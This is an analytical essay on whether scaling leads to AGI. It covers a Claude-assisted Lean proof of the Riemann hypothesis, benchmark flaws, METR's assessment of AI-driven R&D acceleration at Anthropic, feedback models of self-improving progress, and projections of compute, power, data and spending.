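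Alpöge says he steered the work towards the right setting, where a chain of transformations called theta lifts could replace the repetition. Hindustan Times credits him with finding the chain and Claude with working out how long it had to be, whereas Freedom Bunker credits Claude with the chain itself. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also admitted that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his explanation of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". A timeline that he says Claude compiled runs from 6 October to 16 November.

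A skilled number theorist chose the problem and the line of attack, and the model apparently did most of the technical work in about six weeks. Almost everything known about who did what comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude. The company had gone public that week. A full record of Alpöge's exchanges with Claude would be much better evidence of who contributed each idea.

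The correctness of the proof depends much less on trusting him. The code ran to about 17 million lines, and its only direct dependency was Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean. Mint (2026) reported that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified both the statement and the proof as correct on 21 November. The statement needed its own check because Lean confirms that a proof establishes the theorem as written in the code, but not that this theorem is the Riemann hypothesis. Two tools matched it against Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

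Several independent programs then checked the steps. The core of each program, its kernel, is a small piece of code that applies basic rules of logic. Kernels have been written in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Two of the programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false argument.

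The certificate covers only the classical hypothesis, but Alpöge also claims the generalised version, on which large parts of number theory depend. The certificate doesn't help anyone understand the proof. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and he noted that nobody yet fully understands it. That may change soon, because within a week Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*).

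In March the mathematician Terence Tao had said that people prize problems like this one because solving them probably requires a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. He later speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Mathematicians don't yet know whether theta lifts are such a connection. If they are, it will be hard to maintain that language models only recombine what people have written. Mathematicians are still checking a 900-page proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo drafted without AI and had shared with colleagues months earlier. If his proof is correct, people could solve the problem without AI, although Claude would still have been remarkably fast.

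### From high scores to general ability

A benchmark score can understate or overstate a model's ability. In SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of programming, models fix real bugs in public software. In February 2026 OpenAI audited the 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a flawless programmer who had never seen them would score at most about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a score in the nineties could reflect memory as much as skill. Epoch AI later rated the benchmark "Flawed".

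Averaging many benchmarks, as the Epoch index does, reduces the effect of such errors but doesn't show what the average measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analyzed results from a public leaderboard with a method psychologists use to find the abilities behind test scores. The standard version produced one dominant factor, much like general intelligence in people, but this factor seemed mostly to reflect model size. When Kearns treated size separately, the abilities he extracted predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than those from another method based on scaling laws.

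This gives the scaling hypothesis some support, since bigger models in his sample tended to do better on all the benchmarks. But it also means a high index doesn't by itself show a general ability like a person's. His sample may not represent the models of 2026, because reinforcement learning can now raise scores greatly without a larger model.

The biggest doubt is about work that nobody can check automatically. Lean can check any finished proof without a person reading it, so mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well. On the same Friday that Alpöge released his proof, METR published results on tasks that require judgment. It had asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue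 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These are only two kinds of task, and METR's staff may have high standards. Still, skilled researchers routinely design good evaluations, so an AGI should manage it at least some of the time.

Results vary a lot even within programming and research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents succeed without help 79% of the time when they monitor training runs, but only 25% of the time when they write code for running finished models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that tasks OpenAI's agents complete with 80% reliability take a person about 16 minutes. Task lengths extrapolated from the Epoch index are 33 times as long.

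Much of that gap may come from the way METR times its tasks. An expert who knows the project can be up to ten times faster than the newcomers METR times, which would leave a factor of about three for the messiness of real work. Naam also found that the gap widened between June and October 2026, which is more worrying for believers in scaling. The gap would have stayed the same if real work were a fixed number of doublings behind the benchmarks. But researchers may have given their agents harder tasks as the models improved, which would make real progress look slower than it was.

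### More compute or better methods

This record supports the broad reading of the scaling hypothesis for work with checkable answers. Developers kept scaling up and improving the same basic methods, and scores kept rising well past the point where many people expected them to stall. The support is much weaker for work that depends on judgment, which AGI must also be able to do.

The same evidence supports the narrow reading less strongly, because computing power and methods improved together. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power grew about 3.75-fold a year and the efficiency of methods about threefold. If the time horizon grows tenfold a year, it could be proportional to compute raised to the power of 1.74, regardless of methods, or to the efficiency of methods raised to the power of 2.1, regardless of compute. Both formulas fit the trend equally well, as does any mixture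 of them.

Recent cases give mixed evidence about what drives progress. Bengio and colleagues judged that the gains of 2025 came largely without bigger training runs. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the company's new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. That suggests better methods, though the price of using a model is a poor guide to how much compute went into training it. OpenAI also called GPT-6 Astra's training run its largest ever. METR attributes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to help from AI, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of it, according to Naam.

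To separate the effects of methods and computing power, a developer could train one model with 2023 methods and 2026 computing power, and another with 2026 methods and 2023 computing power. The first would be very expensive and probably useless as a product. It would be cheaper to publish the computing power used to train every major model next to its scores, so that outsiders could compare models released years apart but trained with similar amounts.

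## AI in paid work and in AI research

Most benchmarks consist of separate tasks with checkable answers. To test models on work that employers pay for, researchers have given them whole freelance projects and compared documents the models produced with those of professionals. They have also measured whether people work faster with AI. The results are less impressive than the benchmark scores, although many are from 2025. AI research is a special case because a model that speeds it up brings the next model sooner. The indirect reading of the scaling hypothesis depends on how strong that effect is.

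### Whole projects and single documents

The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, such as architectural designs, animations and small video games. The projects had taken the freelancers about 29 hours on average. Agents got the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result. Manus, the best agent at the benchmark's launch, did acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

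OpenAI got very different results with GDPval, which was published a month earlier and covers 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Others in the same occupation then compared a model's answer with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI had reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

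A GDPval task comes with clear instructions and usually requires a single document, whereas a freelance project may require dozens of files that fit together, often in formats that models handle badly, such as video or 3D designs. Suppose a model gets each of a project's ten parts right 71% of the time, and the client will reject the project if any part is bad. The model will then satisfy the client only about 3% of the time. So a model can match professionals on most single documents and still fail at nearly all whole projects.

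All these results predate the strongest models of 2026, and they can't show how much of a freelancer's work GPT-6 Astra could do.

### Whether AI makes programmers faster

A model that can't do a whole job may still help a person do it. In spring 2025 METR ran a randomised trial to measure how much. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* says that 16 experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, most of which would take an hour or two. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Those tasks took about 19% longer than the others, but the programmers believed that AI had made them 20% more productive.

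The sample was small, the programmers knew their projects extremely well and the tools are now old, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026. The gap between what people felt and what METR measured matters more, because much of the later evidence about AI research comes from asking researchers how much faster they feel they work.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that programmers had become so reliant on AI that many would not work without it, and a control group has to. Suppose AI halves the working time of half of all programmers and does nothing for the rest, so that the average saving is 25%. If the programmers who benefit refuse to take part, the trial will find no saving. METR thinks that AI now speeds up programming, but says it can no longer measure the effect reliably with this design.

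In a METR survey published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. The median estimate for speed was higher, at three times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

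More coding may not lead to much more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and changed nothing else, coding would have to be about 36% of the work on a release to produce a 30% gain. The rest might be testing, design, or agreeing on what to build. The lag in downloads also suggests that people may not want much more of the kind of software that AI makes easier to produce.

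This is also a reasonable first guess about AI research. Researchers write a lot of code, but they also choose questions, wait for experiments to finish and argue about what the results mean.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included some 15 interviews. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no payment.

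METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the compute used in different kinds of training, measures of how efficient the methods had become, staff numbers and internal surveys. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Zvi quotes METR's description of the data at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round.)

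The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI combines results from about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, as hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To detect a change of pace, researchers fit one straight line to the earlier models' scores over time and another to the later models' scores, then divide the second slope by the first. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The faster pace is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15.

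That interval covers only the statistical error of one analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices of data and method gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, though 80,000 Hours, a careers research organisation, says nearly all were around two. METR judges overall, partly from non-public evidence, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

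METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Anthropic's compute was certainly growing, but steady growth, such as quadrupling every year, should add about the same number of points each year, so it can't make the line steeper. Something else has to explain the extra points. This fits the broad reading of the scaling hypothesis better than the narrow one.

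METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI supplied roughly 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the pace would be about 1.2 without it. Part of the argument is timing, since the line bends at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. METR also considered hiring, new data and research breakthroughs. According to 80,000 Hours, these may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. One researcher told METR that some promising directions came up only because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

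METR is much less sure of the 80% figure than of the change in pace. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration when it began in late 2025. Staff also told METR that AI mostly helps people with research rather than doing it alone, although there were early signs of autonomous contributions.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from the report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that a public account of what drives the speed-up could show competitors how to achieve it. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and added that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the work.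 ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full statement.

There are still some reasons to trust METR's judgment. Its team had not expected a large acceleration, according to Zvi, and in May METR (2026) publicly criticised an earlier Anthropic report on the same risk, saying that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. But METR also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it.

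### Other explanations for the faster pace

The most obvious alternative explanation is that Anthropic made one big jump. Toby Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs tend to bring a one-off gain. 80,000 Hours reports that he gets a ratio of about 1.4 after allowing for this. For example, if 8 of the 29 points a year that METR measured came from a single jump, the underlying pace would be 21 points a year, or 1.4 times the old 15. The distinction matters a lot for forecasts, because a one-off gain would not be repeated in later years.

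dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways on the forum LessWrong. The data fitted quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump alone did not fit. With so few models since October 2025, it's hard to tell these stories apart from the public scores. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the scores are not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic didn't redact. He may be right, but this asks outsiders to accept evidence they can't see.

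The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The speed of progress has roughly doubled once at each company, at OpenAI in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and at Anthropic about a year later. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's acceleration, because they were not good enough in 2024, so perhaps Anthropic's was also due to large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic later.

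This fits another of METR's results, in which the ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

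The late-arrival explanation seems plausible for the start of the acceleration, and METR itself says that other causes mattered then. But it doesn't explain the interviews, or why METR came to believe that AI's share was growing. The explanations also predict different trends. If reinforcement learning simply arrived late, Anthropic's line should stay straight at its new slope. If AI is increasingly doing the research, the line should keep getting steeper, and OpenAI's and Google's lines should steepen too as their own models become useful for research.

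All of this concerns well-specified tasks. METR does not know how much progress on messier work has sped up.

### Code, surveys and the speed of a company

Anthropic had earlier reported, in *When AI builds itself*, that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

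In July, METR (2026) tried to turn the eightfold increase in code into an estimate of how much more productive a researcher had become. The difficulty is that researchers write more code when code gets cheap, and some of it isn't worth much. METR used a standard economic model:

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

U is the overall gain in a researcher's productivity, g is how much more productive AI makes an hour of coding, and M is the increase in code output, which is 8. β is the share of working time that went to coding before AI, and σ is how easily extra code can replace other work. A researcher can shift from thinking to coding without losing much if σ is high, but if it is low, more code is of little use without more ideas and experiments.

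Surprisingly, the answer doesn't depend heavily on σ, whose value nobody knows. The table shows the overall gain U for two assumed values of β.

| How easily code replaces other work | Coding was 30% of the time | Coding was 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (σ = 0.5) | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| In between (σ = 1) | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Easy (σ = 2) | 1.9 | 2.9 |

If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, AI must have made coding enormously faster for researchers to write eight times as much of it, and that speedup offsets the lower value of the extra code. The share of time spent coding and the quality of the code make a much bigger difference to the results. If the eightfold increase in volume is worth only a fourfold increase, the middle row falls to 1.5 and 2.0.

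Staff estimates are much higher than these. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave the polls very little weight. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), respondents put little effort into their answers, and one person's productivity gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

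Suppose, for example, that a research project takes ten weeks: four for coding, three for waiting while experiments run and three for deciding what to do next. Making the coding 12 times as fast cuts the project to 6.3 weeks, so it moves about 1.6 times as fast overall. Making the coding instantaneous would raise this only to about 1.7. A passage in the LessWrong discussion of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes the same point about whole organisations, that widening the tightest bottleneck helps only until the next-tightest one becomes the limit.

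In the original April 2026 post, Redwood Research guessed with low confidence that AI had made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast. METR's report came seven months later, after several more models had been released, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

### Anthropic's threshold

These estimates matter in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety rules, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold has two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, or Anthropic must expect it to be. AI must also be a plausible cause of the increase, rather than more compute or other inputs.

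In August Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. 80,000 Hours reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any such estimate, so a rule that depends on it is close to arbitrary at this point. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR nevertheless said that the August report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

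In early November Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, read the report and concluded that Anthropic had already met it. 80,000 Hours says the company acknowledged this in a later filing.

### What AI can do without a researcher

For the indirect reading of the scaling hypothesis to be right, AI must at some point do much of the research itself, rather than only help researchers work faster.

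Companies report rapid progress towards this. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes a 2025 study of 132 Anthropic engineers, who said they could fully hand over at most 20% of their tasks to AI, mainly tedious ones. By August 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish, up from almost none early in the year. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the estimate.

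OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", its name for a system that completes well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and direct the work, and they intervened in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

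In an outside check published in July, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to answer research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without trouble, but the papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. A repeat on one paper with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and researchers may be harsh judges of work on their own questions. Stronger models have also come out since July. Still, the agents failed at the part of research that matters most to the indirect reading. Designing a way for models to keep learning after release, for example, would require deciding which experiments are worth running and what an ambiguous result means. This is consistent with McCandlish's statement, which describes METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions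 to training on its own.

Naam's doubts about how well models handle real research tasks are newer than METR's investigation and cover both Google and OpenAI. But he uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, so he can't show that METR was wrong about Anthropic. Both could be right, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and Naam is interested in messy ones. If research consists mostly of messy tasks, a doubling on the index will make the next round of research less than twice as fast.

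### When progress feeds on itself

AI that speeds up AI research doesn't automatically cause an explosion of progress. It depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months, and every later doubling takes r times as long as the one before it. If r is 0.7, the next doubling takes 8.4 months and the one after that takes 5.9. All the doublings together, including the first, take

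12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months

If r is 1.1, the second doubling takes 13.2 months and the third 14.5. Capability still grows, but ever more slowly.

| Ratio r | Five doublings (32-fold) | Ten doublings (1,024-fold) | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| 0.7 | 33 months | 39 months | 40 months |
| 1.0 | 60 months | 120 months | no limit |
| 1.1 | 73 months | 191 months | no limit |

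A ratio of 1 gives ordinary exponential growth, which needs only enough feedback to keep the pace steady. Below 1, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which is impossible, so the pattern has to break at some point. But a lot could change first. At a ratio of 0.7, capability would be about a thousand times its starting level after 39 months.

80,000 Hours imagines a case in which two years of progress first takes one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks, so each period is about 0.5 times as long as the one before. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far beyond any human) within a year.

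The ratio depends on two opposing effects. Better AI makes research faster, but the next doubling usually requires more research because people find the easiest improvements first. So

r = (increase in the research required) / (increase in research speed)

If each doubling requires 1.4 times as much research as the last but makes research twice as fast, each takes 0.7 times as long as the one before (r = 0.7). If it makes research only 1.27 times as fast, each takes 1.1 times as long (r = 1.1). A moderate difference in how useful AI is to researchers therefore determines whether progress explodes or slows down.

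METR's result doesn't establish whether the ratio is above or below 1. A single straight line after October 2025 means the pace changed once. If equal steps on the index correspond to doublings of capability, the doubling time halved and then stayed the same, which would make the later ratio 1. METR saw signs that the acceleration might itself be increasing, but a handful of models over one year, scored on an index that depends on the choice of benchmarks, are too little evidence to tell whether the pace is still rising.

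METR found no sign that a shortage of compute, data or ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic provided more information.

The pattern could still change. In the ten-week project, faster coding alone can make research at most about 1.7 times as fast, unless AI also takes over the decisions or reduces the time spent on experiments. Better judgment might do both, since a researcher who picks the right experiment first doesn't have to wait for five others. If AI's judgment improves slowly, as the study by Kirgis and colleagues suggests it might, people will remain the bottleneck. Checking may also take up more of their time as models produce more work, particularly where mistakes are hard to spot. Large experiments would stay slow even with perfect judgment, because they occupy chips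 that a company could use for something else.

Companies could also deliberately weaken the feedback by not using a new model in their own research until they have tested it. A month of testing would lengthen a 12-month doubling by only 8%. If each doubling took 0.7 times as long as the one before, the fifth would take 2.9 months, and a month of testing would lengthen it by more than a third. Companies would therefore face the most pressure to skip the tests when progress was fastest.

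## Projections of chips, power, data and money

Even if more computing power keeps improving AI models, scaling could fail to produce AGI because AGI might need more compute than the world can supply. The compute used in companies' largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. Chip factories, power stations and data centres take years to build, so growth at that pace can't last, and several forecasters expect it to slow between 2027 and 2030. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, estimates that training compute will then grow three to four times more slowly, so that a scale-up as large as the one in the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years. If AGI needs slightly more compute than companies can reach before the slowdown, it could arrive many years later than the recent trend suggests, unless better methods make up the difference.

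### The trend in training runs

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. The largest training run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that runs of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times Grok 4's compute, and about as large an increase over GPT-4 as GPT-4 was over GPT-2. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, reaching that scale from Grok 4's takes ln(400)/ln(g) years.

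| Growth per year | Years from Grok 4 | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3.7 | spring 2029 |
| 4-fold | 4.3 | late 2029 |
| 3.3-fold | 5.0 | summer 2030 |
| 2.5-fold | 6.5 | early 2032 |

The lower rows are realistic. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Training runs have also become about 1.4 times as long each year, which brings the combined growth to 4.6-fold a year. But Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. If the trend continues, runs will reach that length around May 2027. The last row is the rate at which, according to Epoch AI, worldwide additions of AI computing capacity have grown since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

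### Why models stopped growing in 2025

Each new GPT model up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. To continue that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations, but OpenAI used fewer than it had for the model's predecessor, GPT-4.5. Many people took this as proof that scaling had stopped working, especially because GPT-4.5 had been a disappointment.

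Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two more ordinary reasons. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics chips at the start of 2025. A training run of 10^27 operations would have occupied around half of them for three months, and the company needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. Training models to reason also gave comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. Neither reason implies that bigger pretraining runs had stopped helping. A hundredfold increase in training compute every two years would also require capacity to grow tenfold every year, which Josh You considers unrealistic.

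A new pretraining run of 10^27 operations may have come before 2027, earlier than expected. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Claude Mythos took about that much, since 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for three months at 40% of their top speed perform 1.3 × 10^27 operations. This is an outsider's estimate of how large a run Anthropic could manage, and the company may have used its chips differently. OpenAI also said that Astra's training run was its largest ever, and its pretraining loss fell sharply in 2026. Both suggest that growth had resumed.

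### Electricity and chips

Epoch's 2024 projection worked out the largest run that each of several limits would allow by 2030.

| Possible limit | Largest run, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electricity for a single campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electricity for linked sites across the US | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within the hardware | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

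The last row is included because some training steps must happen in sequence, however many chips a company owns. Epoch expected electricity to run short first. It started from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained in 2024 with about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations is 5,000 times as large, but Epoch assumed that chips would become four times as efficient, that simpler arithmetic would double that efficiency, and that runs would last three times as long. The power needed then rises only about 200-fold, to around 6 gigawatts.

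No single site yet has close to 6 gigawatts. The largest known site on Epoch's list, Anthropic and Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, has about 1.1. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, has said that sites for one gigawatt exist but that finding one for five would be hard. A 6-gigawatt run would therefore probably have to be spread over several sites. Epoch's central guess was that US data centres would have about 30 gigawatts for AI in 2030 and that the best-supplied company could put 8 of them into one run. That leaves little margin over the 6 needed, though Epoch's range for such a run was wide, from 2 to 45.

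Local opposition to data centres could use up the margin. After voters backed limits on them in the November 2026 midterm elections, UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the American capacity expected to open in 2028 at risk, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). If additions would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, losing 30% of them would delay the build-out by only about five months. Pauses lasting years would do far more damage.

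Chips look like less of a problem, if production keeps growing. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. Running at 40% of that speed for six months, it performs about 1.2 × 10^22 operations, so a run of 2 × 10^29 needs about 16 million H100s or their equivalent in newer chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world had slightly over 15 million. If that stock grew 2.5-fold a year for four years, it would approach 600 million, and the run would need less than 3% of it.

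If the stock grew only 1.5-fold a year, the run would need about a fifth of it, which is more than OpenAI's whole share at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts that share at 10% to 15%, and OpenAI has to divide it between training, experiments and customers. A leading company's compute can grow faster than the world supply for a few years if the company takes a bigger share, but a company that already has 15% can increase its share less than sevenfold, even by taking all of the supply.

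The sites that companies plan for the next two years would almost keep up with the trend of fivefold annual growth in training compute. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion campus to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s at the start of 2028, which could complete a training run of about 4.6 × 10^28 FLOP in six months. The trend would require about 6 × 10^28 FLOP by then. But plans often slip. In 2024, Epoch thought advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory were the tightest constraints on chip production, and in autumn 2026 a memory shortage contributed to a weak forecast from Intel.

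### Text to train on

Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens of text per parameter. At that ratio, the compute for a run, in FLOP, is about 0.3 times the square of the number of tokens, so a run with 400 times as much compute needs only 20 times as much data. A run with as much compute as Grok 4's would use about 41 trillion tokens, and a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use about 820 trillion.

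Epoch estimated in 2024 that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow by half by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the usable data. Much of the web is of poor quality, but developers can train on good text more than once. Allowing for all this, Epoch expected the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens. Developers would run out of data at about a quarter of the planned compute if the low figure is right, while the high figure would be enough for the rest of the decade.

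Developers can also have models produce data. Genewein and colleagues think that developers may get past a data shortage fairly smoothly by training models on their own interactions with simulations and the real world. Reinforcement learning already works this way where someone can score the attempts. *Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic because reasoning training may mostly bring out abilities that models gained in pretraining. If so, a shortage of good text would still hold models back.

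### Spending and revenue

The New Carlisle campus cost about $35 billion and has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 per H100. At that price, the computing power of 16 million H100s would cost $800 billion. Epoch estimates that computing power per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year, so the same computing power would cost about $240 billion after four years. The equipment would have to be paid for before the run, though it would remain useful afterward.

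Compute spending is rising fast enough to make such sums conceivable. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

The companies that build most of the data centres have less room to increase their spending faster. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or use savings. Suppose a company's operations bring in $100 billion in cash a year and it spends all of it on capital projects. If that spending then doubles every year while the cash grows by 20%, the company has to find another $80 billion in the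 first year and $256 billion in the second.

OpenAI argues that more compute leads to better models, which bring in the revenue to buy more compute, and it has published charts in which compute and revenue both triple every year. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Toby Ord doubts that the causation is so simple and suggests that revenue growth may instead determine how much compute the company can afford. The charts are consistent with both explanations. If OpenAI is right, a faster scale-up would pay for itself, but if Ord is right, spending on compute will slow whenever revenue growth slows.

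On 5 November 2026, two days after the midterms, the Nasdaq fell 5.5% in its worst day since April 2025, and Nvidia lost almost $450 billion in value (IBTimes UK, *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm*, 2026). *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) connects the fall with the votes against data centres. Rising interest rates and worries about debt also contributed. The cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reached a record.

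A fall in share prices doesn't by itself cancel any data centres, and sales were still growing quickly. AMD's data-centre business, for example, had more than doubled. Smaller companies that depend on loans will be affected first.

Investors may also slow the build-out by waiting for results. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a very large data centre takes one to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Every tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year before investors can see whether the last increase paid off. On this estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster would be delayed from about 2030 to 2035. OpenAI's spending has recently grown faster than the 2.2-fold yearly growth in compute that the essay assumed for it, so the company shows no sign of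 the slowdown yet.

### Ord's slowdown and better algorithms

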